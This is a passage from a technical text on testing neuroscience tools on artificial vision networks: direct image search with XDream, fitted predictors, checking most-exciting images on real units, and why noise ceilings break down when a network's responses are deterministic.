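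Searches from different random starts reached similar activations, with a standard deviation below 10%, but the images differed in their pixels. Xiao and Kreiman then mixed the codes of two such images. In CaffeNet's later layers, the image halfway between them activated the unit less than either original. The unit may have several separate groups of preferred images, or one curved group, so that a straight line between two members passes outside it. Two equally good images needn't look alike, so experimenters should compare preferred images by the responses they evoke.

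XDream doesn't always find the strongest image. When Xiao and Kreiman started the search from a unit's 20 best photographs instead of random codes, the final activation was higher in the later layers, though not in the second. So in those later layers, the searches from random codes must have stopped short of the maximum. Xiao and Kreiman acknowledge that stronger images may exist.

They also built artificial units with preferred images they had designed, to test whether the search could recover them. One unit preferred horizontal stripes in the center and vertical stripes around them, and XDream found this arrangement. This result is encouraging, but such units are simpler than those in a network's late layers, where the search has more trouble.

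### XDream with added noise

Network units lack the variability of neurons, so Xiao and Kreiman added some. On every presentation, they drew a random spike count from a Poisson process whose rate depended on the unit's activation. The search used only these counts. They scaled the rates so that a good image, defined as the expected best of 2,500 random photographs, produced about 20 spikes. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so a count with a mean of 20 typically varies by about 4.5 from one presentation to the next.

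At this noise level, XDream still beat an equal number of random photographs in four of the five layers tested. Its advantage was not significant in CaffeNet's output layer, which contains the goldfish unit. It found super stimuli in two of the layers. When a good image evoked only 5 spikes, about half of the units still yielded a super stimulus in every CaffeNet layer tested except the output layer. The correlation between two trials of the same images was then 0.08, which corresponds to a single-trial noise ceiling of about 0.28. Xiao and Kreiman in effect set this ceiling when they chose the number of spikes.

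Noise also changed which algorithm worked best. Without noise, two methods that estimate a gradient from the responses to slightly different images beat the genetic algorithm in the later layers and lost to it in the earlier ones. With noise, neither beat it in any layer, and the simpler of the two often failed to find good images. A small change to an image might alter the expected count by one spike, and random variation of four or five spikes hides such a difference. The genetic algorithm compares images that differ more, and it doesn't rely on any single comparison.

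This experiment measures how well a search works despite noise. It provides no evidence about a fitted predictor, which would average out some of the noise over its training images before the search began.

### Fitting a substitute or searching directly

Xiao and Kreiman compare these two routes to a problem in computer security. An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier but doesn't have its weights can train a substitute network to imitate it, then use the substitute's gradient to design the attack. The attacker can also search directly by sending images to the classifier and observing its output. A fitted predictor of a neuron is a substitute in this sense, and XDream is a direct search.

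Once a substitute is trained, researchers can query it as often as they like without querying the target again, and its gradient makes the search efficient. But its predictions may be wrong for images unlike its training data, and an image that strongly activates the substitute may not strongly activate the target. Searching directly on the target avoids both risks. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), which presents a gradient-free method for studying image changes that leave a unit's response the same, raises the same concern about digital twins of neurons.

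In their 2019 preprint, Xiao and Kreiman say that a fair comparison should measure how many queries each route needs and how well the substitute's images work on the original target. They did not run this comparison. They cite an argument from security research that direct attacks need fewer queries, but that argument concerns one target at a time.

When many units are of interest, fitting a predictor can take fewer queries than direct search. Suppose an interface returns the activations of 1,000 units for every image, and a good predictor takes 100,000 images to fit. The same images serve all 1,000 units, and showing each unit its own MEI adds 1,000 queries. Direct search would take 10 million queries, at 10,000 presentations per unit. For fewer than about ten units, direct search would take fewer queries than the predictor. The figure of 100,000 is only an assumption, and the break-even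 point moves in proportion to it.

Xiao and Kreiman call combining the fitted predictor with direct search a promising direction, and doing so could reduce the risk in each. The predictor could supply the starting images, and a short direct search could then correct them on the real unit. This might also raise the final activation in the later layers, where good starting images helped XDream most.

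### Networks as a test of the method

Neuroscientists may want to run their method on a network even when they have all its weights, to test the method. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that the field rarely asks whether its analysis tools lead to correct explanations. A complicated system has many plausible explanations, and researchers can easily mistake a satisfying one for a correct one. In a network, they can read and change every activation and connection, and can run follow-up experiments immediately. They also can't blame a failed explanation on an unrecorded brain region or a change in the animal's state.

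For this purpose, the network only has to satisfy the assumptions built into the tool, and it doesn't have to work like a brain. Lindsay compares the situation to recording from two animals that may solve the same task in different ways, where a useful tool should reveal something true about each. The network easily meets the assumptions of recording, fitting and inversion, but it doesn't meet the noise ceiling's assumption that responses vary between trials. In discussing a related case, the study of noise shared between neurons, Lindsay warns that adding noise to a network requires choices that could strongly affect the results.

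Lindsay counts it as an advantage that nobody knows how a trained network works either. A researcher who knows the right answer may steer the analysis towards it without noticing, and made-up test data tend to contain only the simple mechanisms that researchers already expect. She proposes deriving a prediction from the result of the analysis and testing that prediction in a new experiment, instead of comparing the result with a known answer.

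Lindsay grades the outcome on four levels. The analysis may produce nothing interpretable, an intuition too vague to act on, a clear idea for an experiment, or an idea that the experiment then confirms. Preferred images suit this scheme unusually well because researchers don't know beforehand which image a unit prefers, but can measure its response to any image they propose. An MEI with a predicted response is already an idea for an experiment, and it reaches the highest grade if the unit responds as predicted. Lindsay also wants researchers to settle the list of tools and networks in advance and publish every result, including failures. She and David Bau make the same case for testing neuroscience's tools in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*.

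*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) argues mostly in the other direction, that neuroscience's methods can help researchers understand networks. It argues that neuroscientists have learned that the responses of single neurons often can't explain a computation, and that they also have to study connections, population activity and behavior. The two arguments support each other, because researchers who want to use a method on networks need to test it there, and neuroscientists would also learn something about the method from the test.

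In direct search, one such test produced a ranking of algorithms that held up on neurons. *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) compared more than 15 gradient-free algorithms on network units at several depths and noise levels. The best performers were from the CMA-ES family, which learns from earlier generations how to vary the codes. In 12 paired experiments in two monkeys, a CMA-ES algorithm also did better than the genetic algorithm it was meant to replace. The ranking concerned the search, not the accuracy of a predictor.

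### When the best score belongs to the wrong model

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested the fitting step in this way. They started from the finding that networks with very different designs predicted recordings from macaque neurons almost equally well. The standard deviation of the scores across networks was below 0.03 in every area except V1. Either the designs are equally good models of the visual system, or the scores can't be used to tell them apart.

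To find out, they replaced the brain with six networks of known design. Three were ordinary convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18). The others were CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that feed a layer's output back into earlier processing, a vision transformer, and an MLP-Mixer, which alternates between combining information across patches and across features. They used each network in turn as the target and compared how well all six predicted it. The predictor with the same design as the target normally had different random starting weights, but the MLP-Mixer was predicted by an exact copy of itself.

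The predictors were weighted sums of one layer's features, fitted separately to each of 3,000 units per target layer. Lad and colleagues' digital twins of V4 neurons have the same general form, with a linear readout added to a fixed image classifier. The test images were 3,200 pictures of computer-generated objects. A competitor's score was the median correlation across units for its best layer. There was no noise, so the conditions were much better than in any animal.

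The correct design had the highest score for most target layers, but a wrong design scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. When ResNet18 was the target, for example, CORnet-S sometimes scored highest, so a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the target had recurrent connections. In many other layers, the correct design's lead was too small to be statistically significant.

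A second measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), did better. It compares whole populations by testing whether images that evoke similar activity in one network also evoke similar activity in the other. The correct design scored highest for all the targets tested, though some wrong designs scored nearly as high.

Han and colleagues also asked which images separate the designs best, using an identifiability index:

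$$I = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{correct}} - \overline{\text{score}}_{\text{wrong}}}{\text{score}_{\text{correct}} + \overline{\text{score}}_{\text{wrong}}}$$

The bar means an average over the wrong designs. If the correct design scored 0.8 and the others averaged 0.7, the index would be 0.07. The index was higher for photographs and rendered objects than for textures and noise patterns, even in early layers. The number of images may account for some of this difference, because the set of textures and noise patterns had only 135 images, compared with about 3,000 in each of the other sets.

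They then asked the easier question of whether a target was a convolutional network or a transformer, using 12 convolutional and 14 transformer competitors. For many layers, neither measure differed significantly between the two types.

The small number of images probably lowered all of the regression scores. Each fit used about 2,560 images to set the weights of several thousand features, so many combinations of weights could match the training data. Han and colleagues deliberately copied this limit from neuroscience. An experimenter studying a network could use a hundred times as many images and see whether the mistakes disappear.

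These mistakes show that a high score, even without noise, isn't enough to identify what is inside the target. They don't show that the wrong models would produce wrong preferred images, because Han and colleagues never inverted their predictors. Two designs can compute nearly the same function by different means, in which case their preferred images would agree. Han and colleagues suggest designing images on which the competing models disagree. An MEI is a good candidate, since a search that maximizes one model's response often reaches images on which other models give different predictions.

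### Checking the image on the real unit

When the target is a network unit, the experimenter can test an MEI directly by comparing three values: the fitted predictor's response to its MEI, the real unit's response to the same image, and the highest response from the unit that a direct search can find. The search can use activation maximization if the weights are available and a method such as XDream if they aren't.

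Suppose the predicted response to the MEI is 10, the real unit's response to it is 6, and activation maximization under the same limits reaches 9. The MEI then evokes 60% of the predicted response and 67% of the best response found. The first percentage measures how much the predictor overestimates the response, and the second measures how well the MEI drives the unit. The table shows other invented combinations.

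| Predicted | Obtained | Direct search | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 9 | The prediction is too high, and a better image exists |
| 14 | 9 | 9 | The prediction is too high, but the image is as good as the best known |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | The prediction is right, but a better image exists |
| 9 | 9 | 7 | The direct search fell short |

For someone who wants to know what the unit prefers, the second row is a success and the third is a failure, even though the prediction is accurate in the third. In the two-pixel example, the predicted response to the MEI is 3.16, the unit's actual response is 0.63, and its best possible response is 1.41. The MEI evokes only 20% of the predicted response and 45% of the best one, which shows that the predictor is wrong about what the unit prefers, despite its perfect correlation on photographs.

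When the MEI does worse than the direct search, the cause can be found by running the direct search's image, which reached 9, through the fitted predictor. If the predictor gives that image 7, less than the 10 it gives its own MEI, it ranks the two images in the wrong order and the fit is at fault. If it gives the image 12, the inversion missed an image that the predictor scores higher than the MEI. More training data might fix the first problem, while the second requires a better search.

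Both searches should use the same contrast, image size, blurring, learned generator (if any) and number of random starts. Suppose the experimenter blurs the MEI during inversion but allows fine-grained noise in activation maximization, and the noise drives the unit to 25. The comparison would then be 6 against 25, and most of the gap would come from the blur.

Percentages also need a meaningful zero. Many units can't have negative responses, but others, including the class scores of most classifiers, can. For these, it is safer to measure from the unit's average response to photographs. If that average were 2, the MEI in the first row would achieve $(6-2)/(9-2)$, or 57%, of the best known increase.

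The direct search gives only a lower bound on the strongest possible response, since a better image may exist. The MEI's share of the true maximum could therefore be lower than 67%, but not higher. If the MEI produces a stronger response than the image found by direct search, as in the last row of the table, the MEI's response becomes the new bound.

An MEI can also pass the check and still contain misleading details. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Chris Olah points out that part of a synthesized image may excite the predictor's artificial neurons without being necessary for the biological one, because the rest of the image could be enough to evoke a strong response. With a network unit, the experimenter can look for such parts by replacing one patch at a time with gray. If graying a patch lowers the prediction from 10 to 7 but leaves the real response at 6, that patch probably reflects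 a quirk of the predictor. Testing a hundred patches this way takes a hundred queries, which is easy with a network but hard with a neuron.

Bladon and Bent have only the first of the three numbers for their synthesized face. They cautiously interpret it as a sign that the image suits the features of the underlying vision model better than photographs do. If they had targeted a network layer instead of a human brain, they could have obtained the second number in one pass.

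### Testing the acceptance rule

The check could also show whether a good score on photographs is a sound reason to accept an MEI. Testing MEIs for neurons that the rule rejects would take up scarce recording time in animals, but an experimenter can test one for every unit in a network layer and see whether the images become much worse below some score.

To mimic a brain experiment, an experimenter could add noise to the units' responses to about 5,000 images, fit the predictor to those, and use exact responses for the final check. The experimenter could then count how many units pass a cutoff, such as the 0.4 that Lad and colleagues used for macaque neurons, and how many of those have poor MEIs. The result would depend on the noise added and on how closely the layer resembles the brain area, so no single network could validate a cutoff for neurons.

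Three arXiv searches in December 2026 found no study that combines recording, fitting, inversion and acceptance against a noise ceiling on an artificial vision network. The searches covered only arXiv, so such a study may exist elsewhere. Xiao and Kreiman measured the responses of real network units to synthesized images but fitted no predictor, while Han and colleagues fitted predictors but synthesized no images. Substitute-model attacks come closer, since the attacker fits a copy of the target network, uses the copy to search for an image and then tests that image on the target. But attackers usually look for a tiny change to an existing photograph that alters the network's classification, and a copy good enough for that may still mispredict the target's response to an image built from random pixels.

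## Why repeating an image gives no useful ceiling in a trained network

An experimenter can easily show a network unit the same image any number of times. The responses are normally identical, though, which makes the noise ceiling the same for every unit.

### The ceiling without noise

The ceiling, $\sqrt{S/(S+N/n)}$, depends on the signal variance $S$, the noise variance $N$ and the number of trials $n$. In an ordinary trained network $N = 0$, so the fraction becomes $S/S$ and the ceiling is 1 for any number of trials, as long as the unit's response differs between at least two of the test images.

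If all the trials are identical, every method of estimating the ceiling gives 1. The averages of any two halves of the trials are the same, so they correlate perfectly, and the Spearman–Brown correction leaves a correlation of 1 unchanged. The across-trial variance method has no noise to subtract, and the oracle correlation compares each trial with copies of itself.

With a ceiling of 1, normalized correlation equals raw correlation, and the ceiling can't be used to filter out units whose responses barely vary across images. Suppose one unit has a signal variance of 1 and another of 0.0001, so that the second unit's responses vary a hundredth as much. In a brain, with a noise variance of 4 and ten trials per image, their ceilings would be 0.845 and 0.016, and any reliability threshold would reject the second. In a network both ceilings are 1, so the same threshold would keep both units.

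Walker and colleagues began their selection by keeping the half of the neurons with the highest oracle correlations. In a network layer, every unit whose response varies across images would tie for the highest correlation. Their later steps would still work, but they would rank units only by how well the two predictors performed.

A fixed cutoff on the raw correlation is more consistent for network units than for neurons. The cutoff of 0.4 that Franke and colleagues used for neurons was strict for noisy cells and lenient for reliable ones. For a network unit, passing this cutoff always means that the predictor captures at least 16% of the variance, if its predictions are on the right scale. But a ceiling of 1 gives no reason to choose 0.4 over 0.3 or 0.9.

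### What a low score measures

A deterministic unit's response is entirely predictable in principle, so a correlation below 1 comes from the predictor. The predictor may have had too few training images or may lack features it needs.

Suppose a unit's response is a weighted sum of 1,000 independent, normally distributed features with equal variance, and the predictor has exactly these features, so only the 1,000 weights have to be fitted. With fewer than 1,000 training images, many sets of weights match all the responses. If the fit uses the set with the smallest weights, a predictor trained on $m$ images has a correlation of about $\sqrt{m/1000}$ with the unit on new images. The correlation is about 0.50 with 250 training images and 0.71 with 500, and it reaches 1 with 1,000.

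Now suppose another unit adds two uncorrelated features of equal variance, and the predictor has only one of them. The predictor's correlation with the unit is $1/\sqrt{2}$, which is also 0.71, and more images will not raise it.

A neuroscientist whose predictor scored 0.71 on a neuron with a ceiling of 0.71 could stop improving it, because it would have captured the whole signal. For either network unit, the same score leaves half of the variance unexplained. The experimenter can find out why by training on more images and, if that doesn't help, by giving the predictor a larger core.

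In the noise-free tests by Han and colleagues, noise in the target could not explain a difference between two predictors' scores for the same layer.

The score still depends partly on the unit. With the same predictor and images, a unit that combines many features in a complicated way will usually score lower than a simple one. The scores therefore rank units by how hard they are for that predictor to fit, and a predictor with different features might rank them differently.

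### Units that never respond

Many network units apply a rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero. A unit that detects something rare can therefore output exactly zero for every test image. Its signal variance and noise variance are then both zero, so its ceiling is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

*Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) uses an equivalent formula in which the problem is easier to see:

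$$c_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}\frac{N}{S}}}$$

When only the noise is zero, $N/S$ is 0 and the ceiling is 1. When the signal is zero, $N/S$ is undefined, which is why Maier and colleagues restrict their formulas to units with some signal variance. The predictor's raw correlation is also undefined in that case, because it would be a correlation with a constant.

A unit may not respond to any photograph in a test set because the set is too small. If a unit responds to one photograph in a thousand, a random set of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none that activate it. For a set of 5,000, the chance is below 1%.

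A silent neuron causes less trouble, because its occasional random spikes give it some noise variance. Its estimated ceiling is usually low, and a reliability filter will probably remove it. For a silent network unit, the software typically returns an error value, which many programs skip when they compute an average, so the reported average covers only the units that responded. Replacing the missing scores with 0 would penalize a predictor that correctly predicted silence, while replacing them with 1 would reward any predictor. It is better to report how many units were silent and show those units more images.

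Activation maximization can also reveal what a silent unit responds to, but a search that starts from random pixels may never move, because the gradient of a rectified output is usually zero wherever the output is zero. The experimenter can avoid this by maximizing the rectifier's input instead of its output.

Units that respond to only one test image are also a problem, because their ceiling is 1 but the correlation depends entirely on that image. If a unit responds to one of 100 test photographs, a predictor that responds only to the same photograph scores 1, and a predictor that responds only to a different one scores −0.01.

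### What counts as a repeat

Some networks do give different responses to the same image. Whether this variation is noise depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Maier and colleagues describe each trial by a set of attributes, such as the experimental setup and the subject's internal state. They define the reproducible part of the response as its average when these attributes are fixed and everything else varies, and count the rest as noise.

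An experimenter can fix only a few attributes of a trial in an animal, because no one can return a brain to the exact state it was in on the previous trial, but can fix all of them in a network, even the random numbers. Computers usually generate random numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, so restarting from the same value gives the same numbers and the same response. The experimenter can therefore make the noise variance of almost any network unit zero.

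Computing a noise ceiling from repeats of an image requires a reason to let something vary between repeats. The best reason is that it also varies when people use the network for its intended purpose, which isn't true of several common sources of variation.

### Dropout left on

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a unit's inputs to zero on each pass, which discourages the network from relying too much on any one input. People commonly turn it off when they use the trained model to make predictions (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013, *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*). An experimenter who wants variable responses can leave it on. Each repeat then uses the same image and weights but a new random selection of zeroed inputs.

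For a linear unit, the size of the variation is easy to calculate. Let $z_j$ be the contribution of input $j$, meaning the input multiplied by its weight. With drop probability $p$, the contribution becomes 0 with probability $p$ and $z_j/(1-p)$ otherwise. The scaling keeps its average at $z_j$. The average of its square is $z_j^2/(1-p)$, so its variance is

$$\frac{z_j^2}{1-p} - z_j^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\,z_j^2$$

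The inputs drop out independently, so their variances add up:

$$N = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j z_j^2$$

*Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) gives the same factor, $p/(1-p)$, for the relative variance of dropout noise. Wager and colleagues include an extra factor of one half in their variance formula, which appears to be a slip, since the formula that follows from it is correct only without that factor.

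Suppose a unit has 100 inputs that contribute 0.1 each, and $p$ is 0.5. Its mean response is 10. The squared contributions add up to $100 \times 0.01 = 1$, and $p/(1-p)$ is also 1, so the noise variance is 1. On a typical pass, between 45 and 55 inputs remain and contribute 0.2 each, which gives a response between 9 and 11.

To get a ceiling, suppose also that the unit's signal variance is 1 and that the squared contributions add up to about 1 for every image. The table shows how the ceiling changes when the experimenter changes $p$.

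| Drop probability $p$ | Noise variance | Ceiling, one pass | Ceiling, ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.949 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.953 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.447 | 0.845 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.316 | 0.725 |

The weights and images are the same in every row. The experimenter can produce any ceiling between 0 and 1 by choosing $p$. At 0.8, the unit has the same ceilings as the noisy neuron used as the example for the estimation methods.

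Dividing by this ceiling only corrects for the reduction in correlation that dropout caused. The experimenter could have obtained the same normalized correlation by turning dropout off and running each image once.

Dropout noise does reflect how evenly a unit's response is spread over its inputs. A unit that gets its mean response of 10 from four inputs contributing 2.5 each has a noise variance of 25 at $p = 0.5$, compared with 1 for the unit with 100 inputs. For linear units, changing $p$ moves all the ceilings but never changes their order, because the order depends only on the ratio of $S$ to the sum of squared contributions. A researcher might use this ranking to find units that depend on a few inputs. But a predictor can fit such a unit perfectly, so a low rank is no reason to distrust the unit's preferred image.

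For nonlinear units, dropout also changes the average response. Suppose a unit's input to the rectifier is −0.5 for some image. With dropout off, the unit outputs zero. If dropout adds roughly normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the input is sometimes positive, and the average output is about 0.20. The ceiling then applies to a slightly different unit from the one people normally use, and the two may have different preferred images.

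Stochastic depth skips whole blocks of layers at random during training. If the surviving blocks are scaled up as in dropout, the dropout formula applies with each block as one input. A block that contributes 5 to a unit's mean response of 10, with a 20% chance of being skipped, produces a noise variance of $0.25 \times 25 = 6.25$. The variation is large because there are few blocks to average over, but as with dropout, it depends on a probability the experimenter chooses.

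Researchers do leave dropout on at test time for other purposes. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, tried it when comparing networks trained from different seeds. Leaving dropout on could make the networks more alike but did not remove their differences.

Others add noise directly, as Xiao and Kreiman did when they turned activations into random spike counts. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) added noise to network features to compare them fairly with noisy recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex. To check the noise model, the researchers applied it to the recordings and compared the result with using fewer trials. The artificial noise reduced performance more than removing real trials did. They considered this acceptable because it put the networks at a disadvantage in the comparison.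 The mismatch would be more of a problem for a noise ceiling, since even noise designed to imitate a recording would give the wrong value.

### Batch normalization in training mode

Networks usually process images in groups called batches. Batch normalization rescales each unit's activation by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. During training, the network computes both from the current batch. Afterwards it normally uses fixed values based on the training data. *Batch Normalization* (2015), which introduced the technique, explains that the network switches because its output should depend only on the input.

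If the experimenter leaves the network in training mode, an image's response depends on the other images in its batch. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) points out that moving an image from one batch to another changes the network's prediction for it. The response to a repeated image therefore varies only if the other images in the batch change.

Shekhovtsov and Flach (2018), in *Stochastic Normalizations as Bayesian Learning*, passed random batches through a trained network with eight convolutional layers and measured how much the batch statistics varied. The effect on a unit is a random scaling and a random shift. The scaling factor had an average standard deviation between 0.02 and 0.071, depending on the layer.

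Normalized activations have a variance of about 1 across images, so in the noisiest layer the scaling adds a noise variance of $0.071^2$, or 0.005. Under Shekhovtsov and Flach's statistical model, the shift adds about twice as much, for a total of 0.015 and a single-trial ceiling of 0.993. In the quietest layer the ceiling would be 0.999. These rough estimates leave out any noise passed on from earlier layers.

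Shekhovtsov and Flach also found that the variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. Cutting the batch size to a quarter would therefore lower the ceiling in the noisiest layer from 0.993 to about 0.971. As with dropout, the experimenter sets the ceiling, here by choosing the batch size.

Some people use batch statistics on purpose after training. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) tested whether this improves networks' performance on images unlike their training data, such as blurred or noisy photographs. The variation is part of normal use in such a system, so a ceiling based on it could be meaningful if the experimenter draws the other images in the batch from the same source as the system's users do. But the study found that statistics from other images with the same kind of change worked almost as well as those from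 the exact batch. The system could therefore use fixed statistics for each kind of change, which would remove the variation with little loss of performance.

### Rounding differences

Even with every random process turned off, a network can give slightly different results from one run to the next. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) illustrate this in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* with a toy computer that keeps one significant digit. It rounds 11 to 10, so $(7+4)-5$ gives 5, while $7+(4-5)$ gives 6.

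Researchers ran image classifiers on 75 hardware platforms. On the 64 that used ordinary processors, repeating a run never changed the result. On the 11 with graphics processors (GPUs), 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs. In a closer test, running one network on the same image 33 times on one GPU gave four distinct results.

The variation came from how the software chose its convolution algorithm. A GPU can compute a convolution in several ways that are mathematically equivalent but round differently. At the start of each session, the software timed each method once and picked the fastest, and small delays elsewhere in the computer could change which one it picked. Each of the 33 runs was a new session, so repeats used the same image and weights but possibly a different algorithm. When Schlögl and colleagues controlled for this choice and the other causes they had identified, the variation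 disappeared.

Other software and hardware choices have similar effects. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that recent NVIDIA GPUs often run nominally 32-bit calculations in a format that rounds the inputs more coarsely. In language models, the order of operations can also depend on how many requests a server is handling. According to *DiFR* (2025), software designed to avoid this dependence can give identical results every time if the model, program and device stay the same.

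The differences are usually tiny. In an example from Schlögl and colleagues, one processor computes a confidence of 0.98742348 that a picture shows a shirt, and another computes 0.98742346. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi computers. When all four used the same backend (the code that does the arithmetic), their outputs were identical to the last bit. Switching the backend on one device changed the outputs for all 1,000 test images but none of the predicted labels. On average, about 15 of the 23 bits that store a number's digits agreed. An 8-bit version of the network gave identical outputs throughout.

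Agreement to 15 bits means a relative difference of about 0.003%. For a unit with a mean response of 10 and a signal variance of 1, variation of that size would give a ceiling of about 0.99999995. Agreement was much worse in the network's first layer, at 2.6 bits on average. This is probably less serious than it looks, because Schlögl and colleagues define the measure by the worst match among all the values in a layer. The worst match is likely to be for a value close to zero, where a tiny error is proportionally large.

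Rounding differences could still distort a selection based on ranks. If every oracle correlation is 1, the tie is obvious, but if rounding spreads the correlations from 0.99999990 to 0.99999999, software that keeps the top half will select units by their rounding errors.

They can also affect inversion, as they did when Bladon and Bent's repeated searches diverged, and a noise ceiling does not detect this effect.

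### Random crops

Many training programs randomly crop each photograph before showing it to the network, so two passes with the same photograph give different responses. Unlike all the other sources of variation, this one changes the pixels that reach the network, so the unit has responded once to each of two different images.

Counting the differences between crops as noise gives a ceiling for a predictor whose input identifies the photograph but not the crop. Suppose the average response to a photograph has a variance of 1 across photographs, and the response has a variance of 4 across crops of the same photograph. The single-trial ceiling is then 0.447. A predictor that receives the actual crop has a ceiling of 1.

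The variance between crops is a useful measure of how much the unit's response changes when the picture shifts, but a low value doesn't make a unit more trustworthy. A unit that detects an eye at one exact position would look very unreliable under random cropping, even if it never missed an eye at that position.

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra avoided the problem in their tests of two larger networks. They cropped every photograph once, at its center, and used a checksum to confirm that each device received exactly the same data. An experimenter can do the same before treating two presentations of an image as repeats.

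### Noise that belongs to the network

A few networks include noise in their computation by design, so they draw random numbers on every run. In these networks, repeated trials measure a real property of the unit.

VOneNets are the clearest example in vision. They replace the first layers of an image classifier with a model of V1 made of fixed striped filters, a simple nonlinear step and a noise generator. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) describes the noise as fitted to primate recordings and active during both training and use. VOneNets also took the top three places when Han and colleagues scored networks on V1 recordings.

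The noise is large because the generator imitates the Poisson variability of spike counts. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tested a simplified version that adds normally distributed noise with a variance equal to the size of the activation. A unit with an activation of 9 then has a standard deviation of 3 between passes. If its signal variance is also 9, its single-trial ceiling is 0.71. The filters before the generator still have a ceiling of 1, and every later unit that depends on the noisy ones inherits some of their variation.

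Dapello and colleagues give evidence that such noise affects how a network works. They trained speech-recognition networks with a noise layer and tested them on adversarial examples, recordings with small changes designed to cause mistakes. Training with noise reduced these mistakes even when the noise was off during the test, and leaving it on reduced them further. In such a network, later layers receive the variable response, so a unit with a very low single-trial ceiling can give them little information about the input.

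Even here, the ceiling depends on the kind of noise the designers chose. Dapello and colleagues also built a VOneNet with normally distributed noise, scaled to match the average activity over all units, and it performed about as well as the original. Suppose two units have mean activations of 1 and 9 and a signal variance of 1 each. If each unit's noise variance equals its mean, their ceilings are 0.71 and 0.32. If both have a noise variance of 5, the average of the two means, both ceilings are 0.41. Units could therefore rank differently in two networks that behave similarly. Although each ranking would be correct for its own network, it wouldn't show which units have the more trustworthy MEIs.

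Spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses like neurons, can vary even more. In *Spiking mode-based neural networks* (2023), a network trained to recognize handwritten digits had a variance-to-mean ratio mostly between 2 and 4 across repeats of the same input. With a mean count of 5 and a ratio of 3, the noise variance would be 15, and a signal variance of 10 would give a single-trial ceiling of 0.63. *Exploiting Noise as a Resource for Computation and Learning* (2023) treats noise inside the units as part of how a spiking network computes and learns.

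A model that describes a picture in words may choose each word at random from a list of likely ones, but this happens after the network has processed the picture, so the responses of the units that process it don't vary. In an image generator based on diffusion, random noise enters at the start and affects the units themselves. If the experimenter adds that noise to the test picture, each pass has a different input, much as with random cropping.

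An experimenter can check whether a network's variation is suitable for a noise ceiling as follows.

1. Set the network up as its users run it, with dropout and batch normalization in their normal modes.
2. Fix the weights, the exact pixels, the other images in the batch, the software and the device.
3. Run the same image several times. If the responses are identical, the ceiling is 1 and there is nothing to estimate.
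4. If they differ, restart the random number generator from the same value before each run. If the responses now agree, random draws caused the variation. If they still differ, rounding is the likely cause.
5. If random draws were the cause, turn them off and test the network on its usual task. A change in performance shows that the network's behavior depends on the noise.

A network that reaches the last step and whose performance changes there is a good candidate for a repeat-based ceiling. The result also depends on the task. Without its noise, a VOneNet might still classify ordinary photographs well but become easier to fool, so the test should include whatever the noise is supposed to help with. Being able to remove the noise doesn't disqualify the network. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) used VOneNets without the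 noise generator, but those are different networks with a ceiling of 1.

The number of trials should also match normal use. Dapello and colleagues mention earlier defenses against adversarial examples that run the network several times with different noise and combine the results. If such a system averages a unit's response over ten passes, the relevant ceiling is the one for a ten-trial average.

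Even a meaningful ceiling, though, matters less for accepting an MEI in a network than in a brain, because each pass through a network takes little compute. A unit with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4 has a single-trial ceiling of 0.447, but averaging over 10,000 passes raises it to 0.9998. The experimenter can fit the predictor to these averages and compare its predicted response to the MEI with the unit's average response to the same image, with almost no noise left to correct for. Direct search also needs averaging, because the gradient of a noisy network changes from pass to pass. When Dapello and colleagues designed attacks on their noisy networks, they averaged the gradient over several passes before each step, and the same should work for activation maximization.

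## Ceilings taken from retrained networks and from stronger predictors

Repeating an image gives no useful ceiling in most trained networks, so an experimenter might instead retrain the network from another seed and treat the two networks as two trials, or fit the strongest predictor available and use its score as the ceiling. Both methods usually give a number below 1. But the true limit for a deterministic unit is still 1, so these numbers must measure something other than that limit.

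### Unit 17 in another network

A repeat-based ceiling assumes that every trial comes from the same unit. Retraining breaks this assumption because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping units 17 and 40, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of 96 units has about $10^{150}$ equivalent orders, and the random starting weights determine which one training produces, so unit 17 might detect a vertical edge in one network and a patch of green in the next.

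Suppose an experimenter ignores this and treats unit 17 in ten networks as ten trials of one unit. If the ten signals are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, their average has a variance of 0.1. The across-trial variance method treats all the differences between networks as noise, so the estimated signal variance is 0.1 minus 1/10, or zero. The ceiling is therefore also zero, although each unit's responses are perfectly repeatable.

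### Matching units and mapping between them

The experimenter therefore has to find each unit's counterpart first. In one-to-one matching, every unit in network A gets its own partner in network B, and an algorithm picks the pairing with the highest average correlation:

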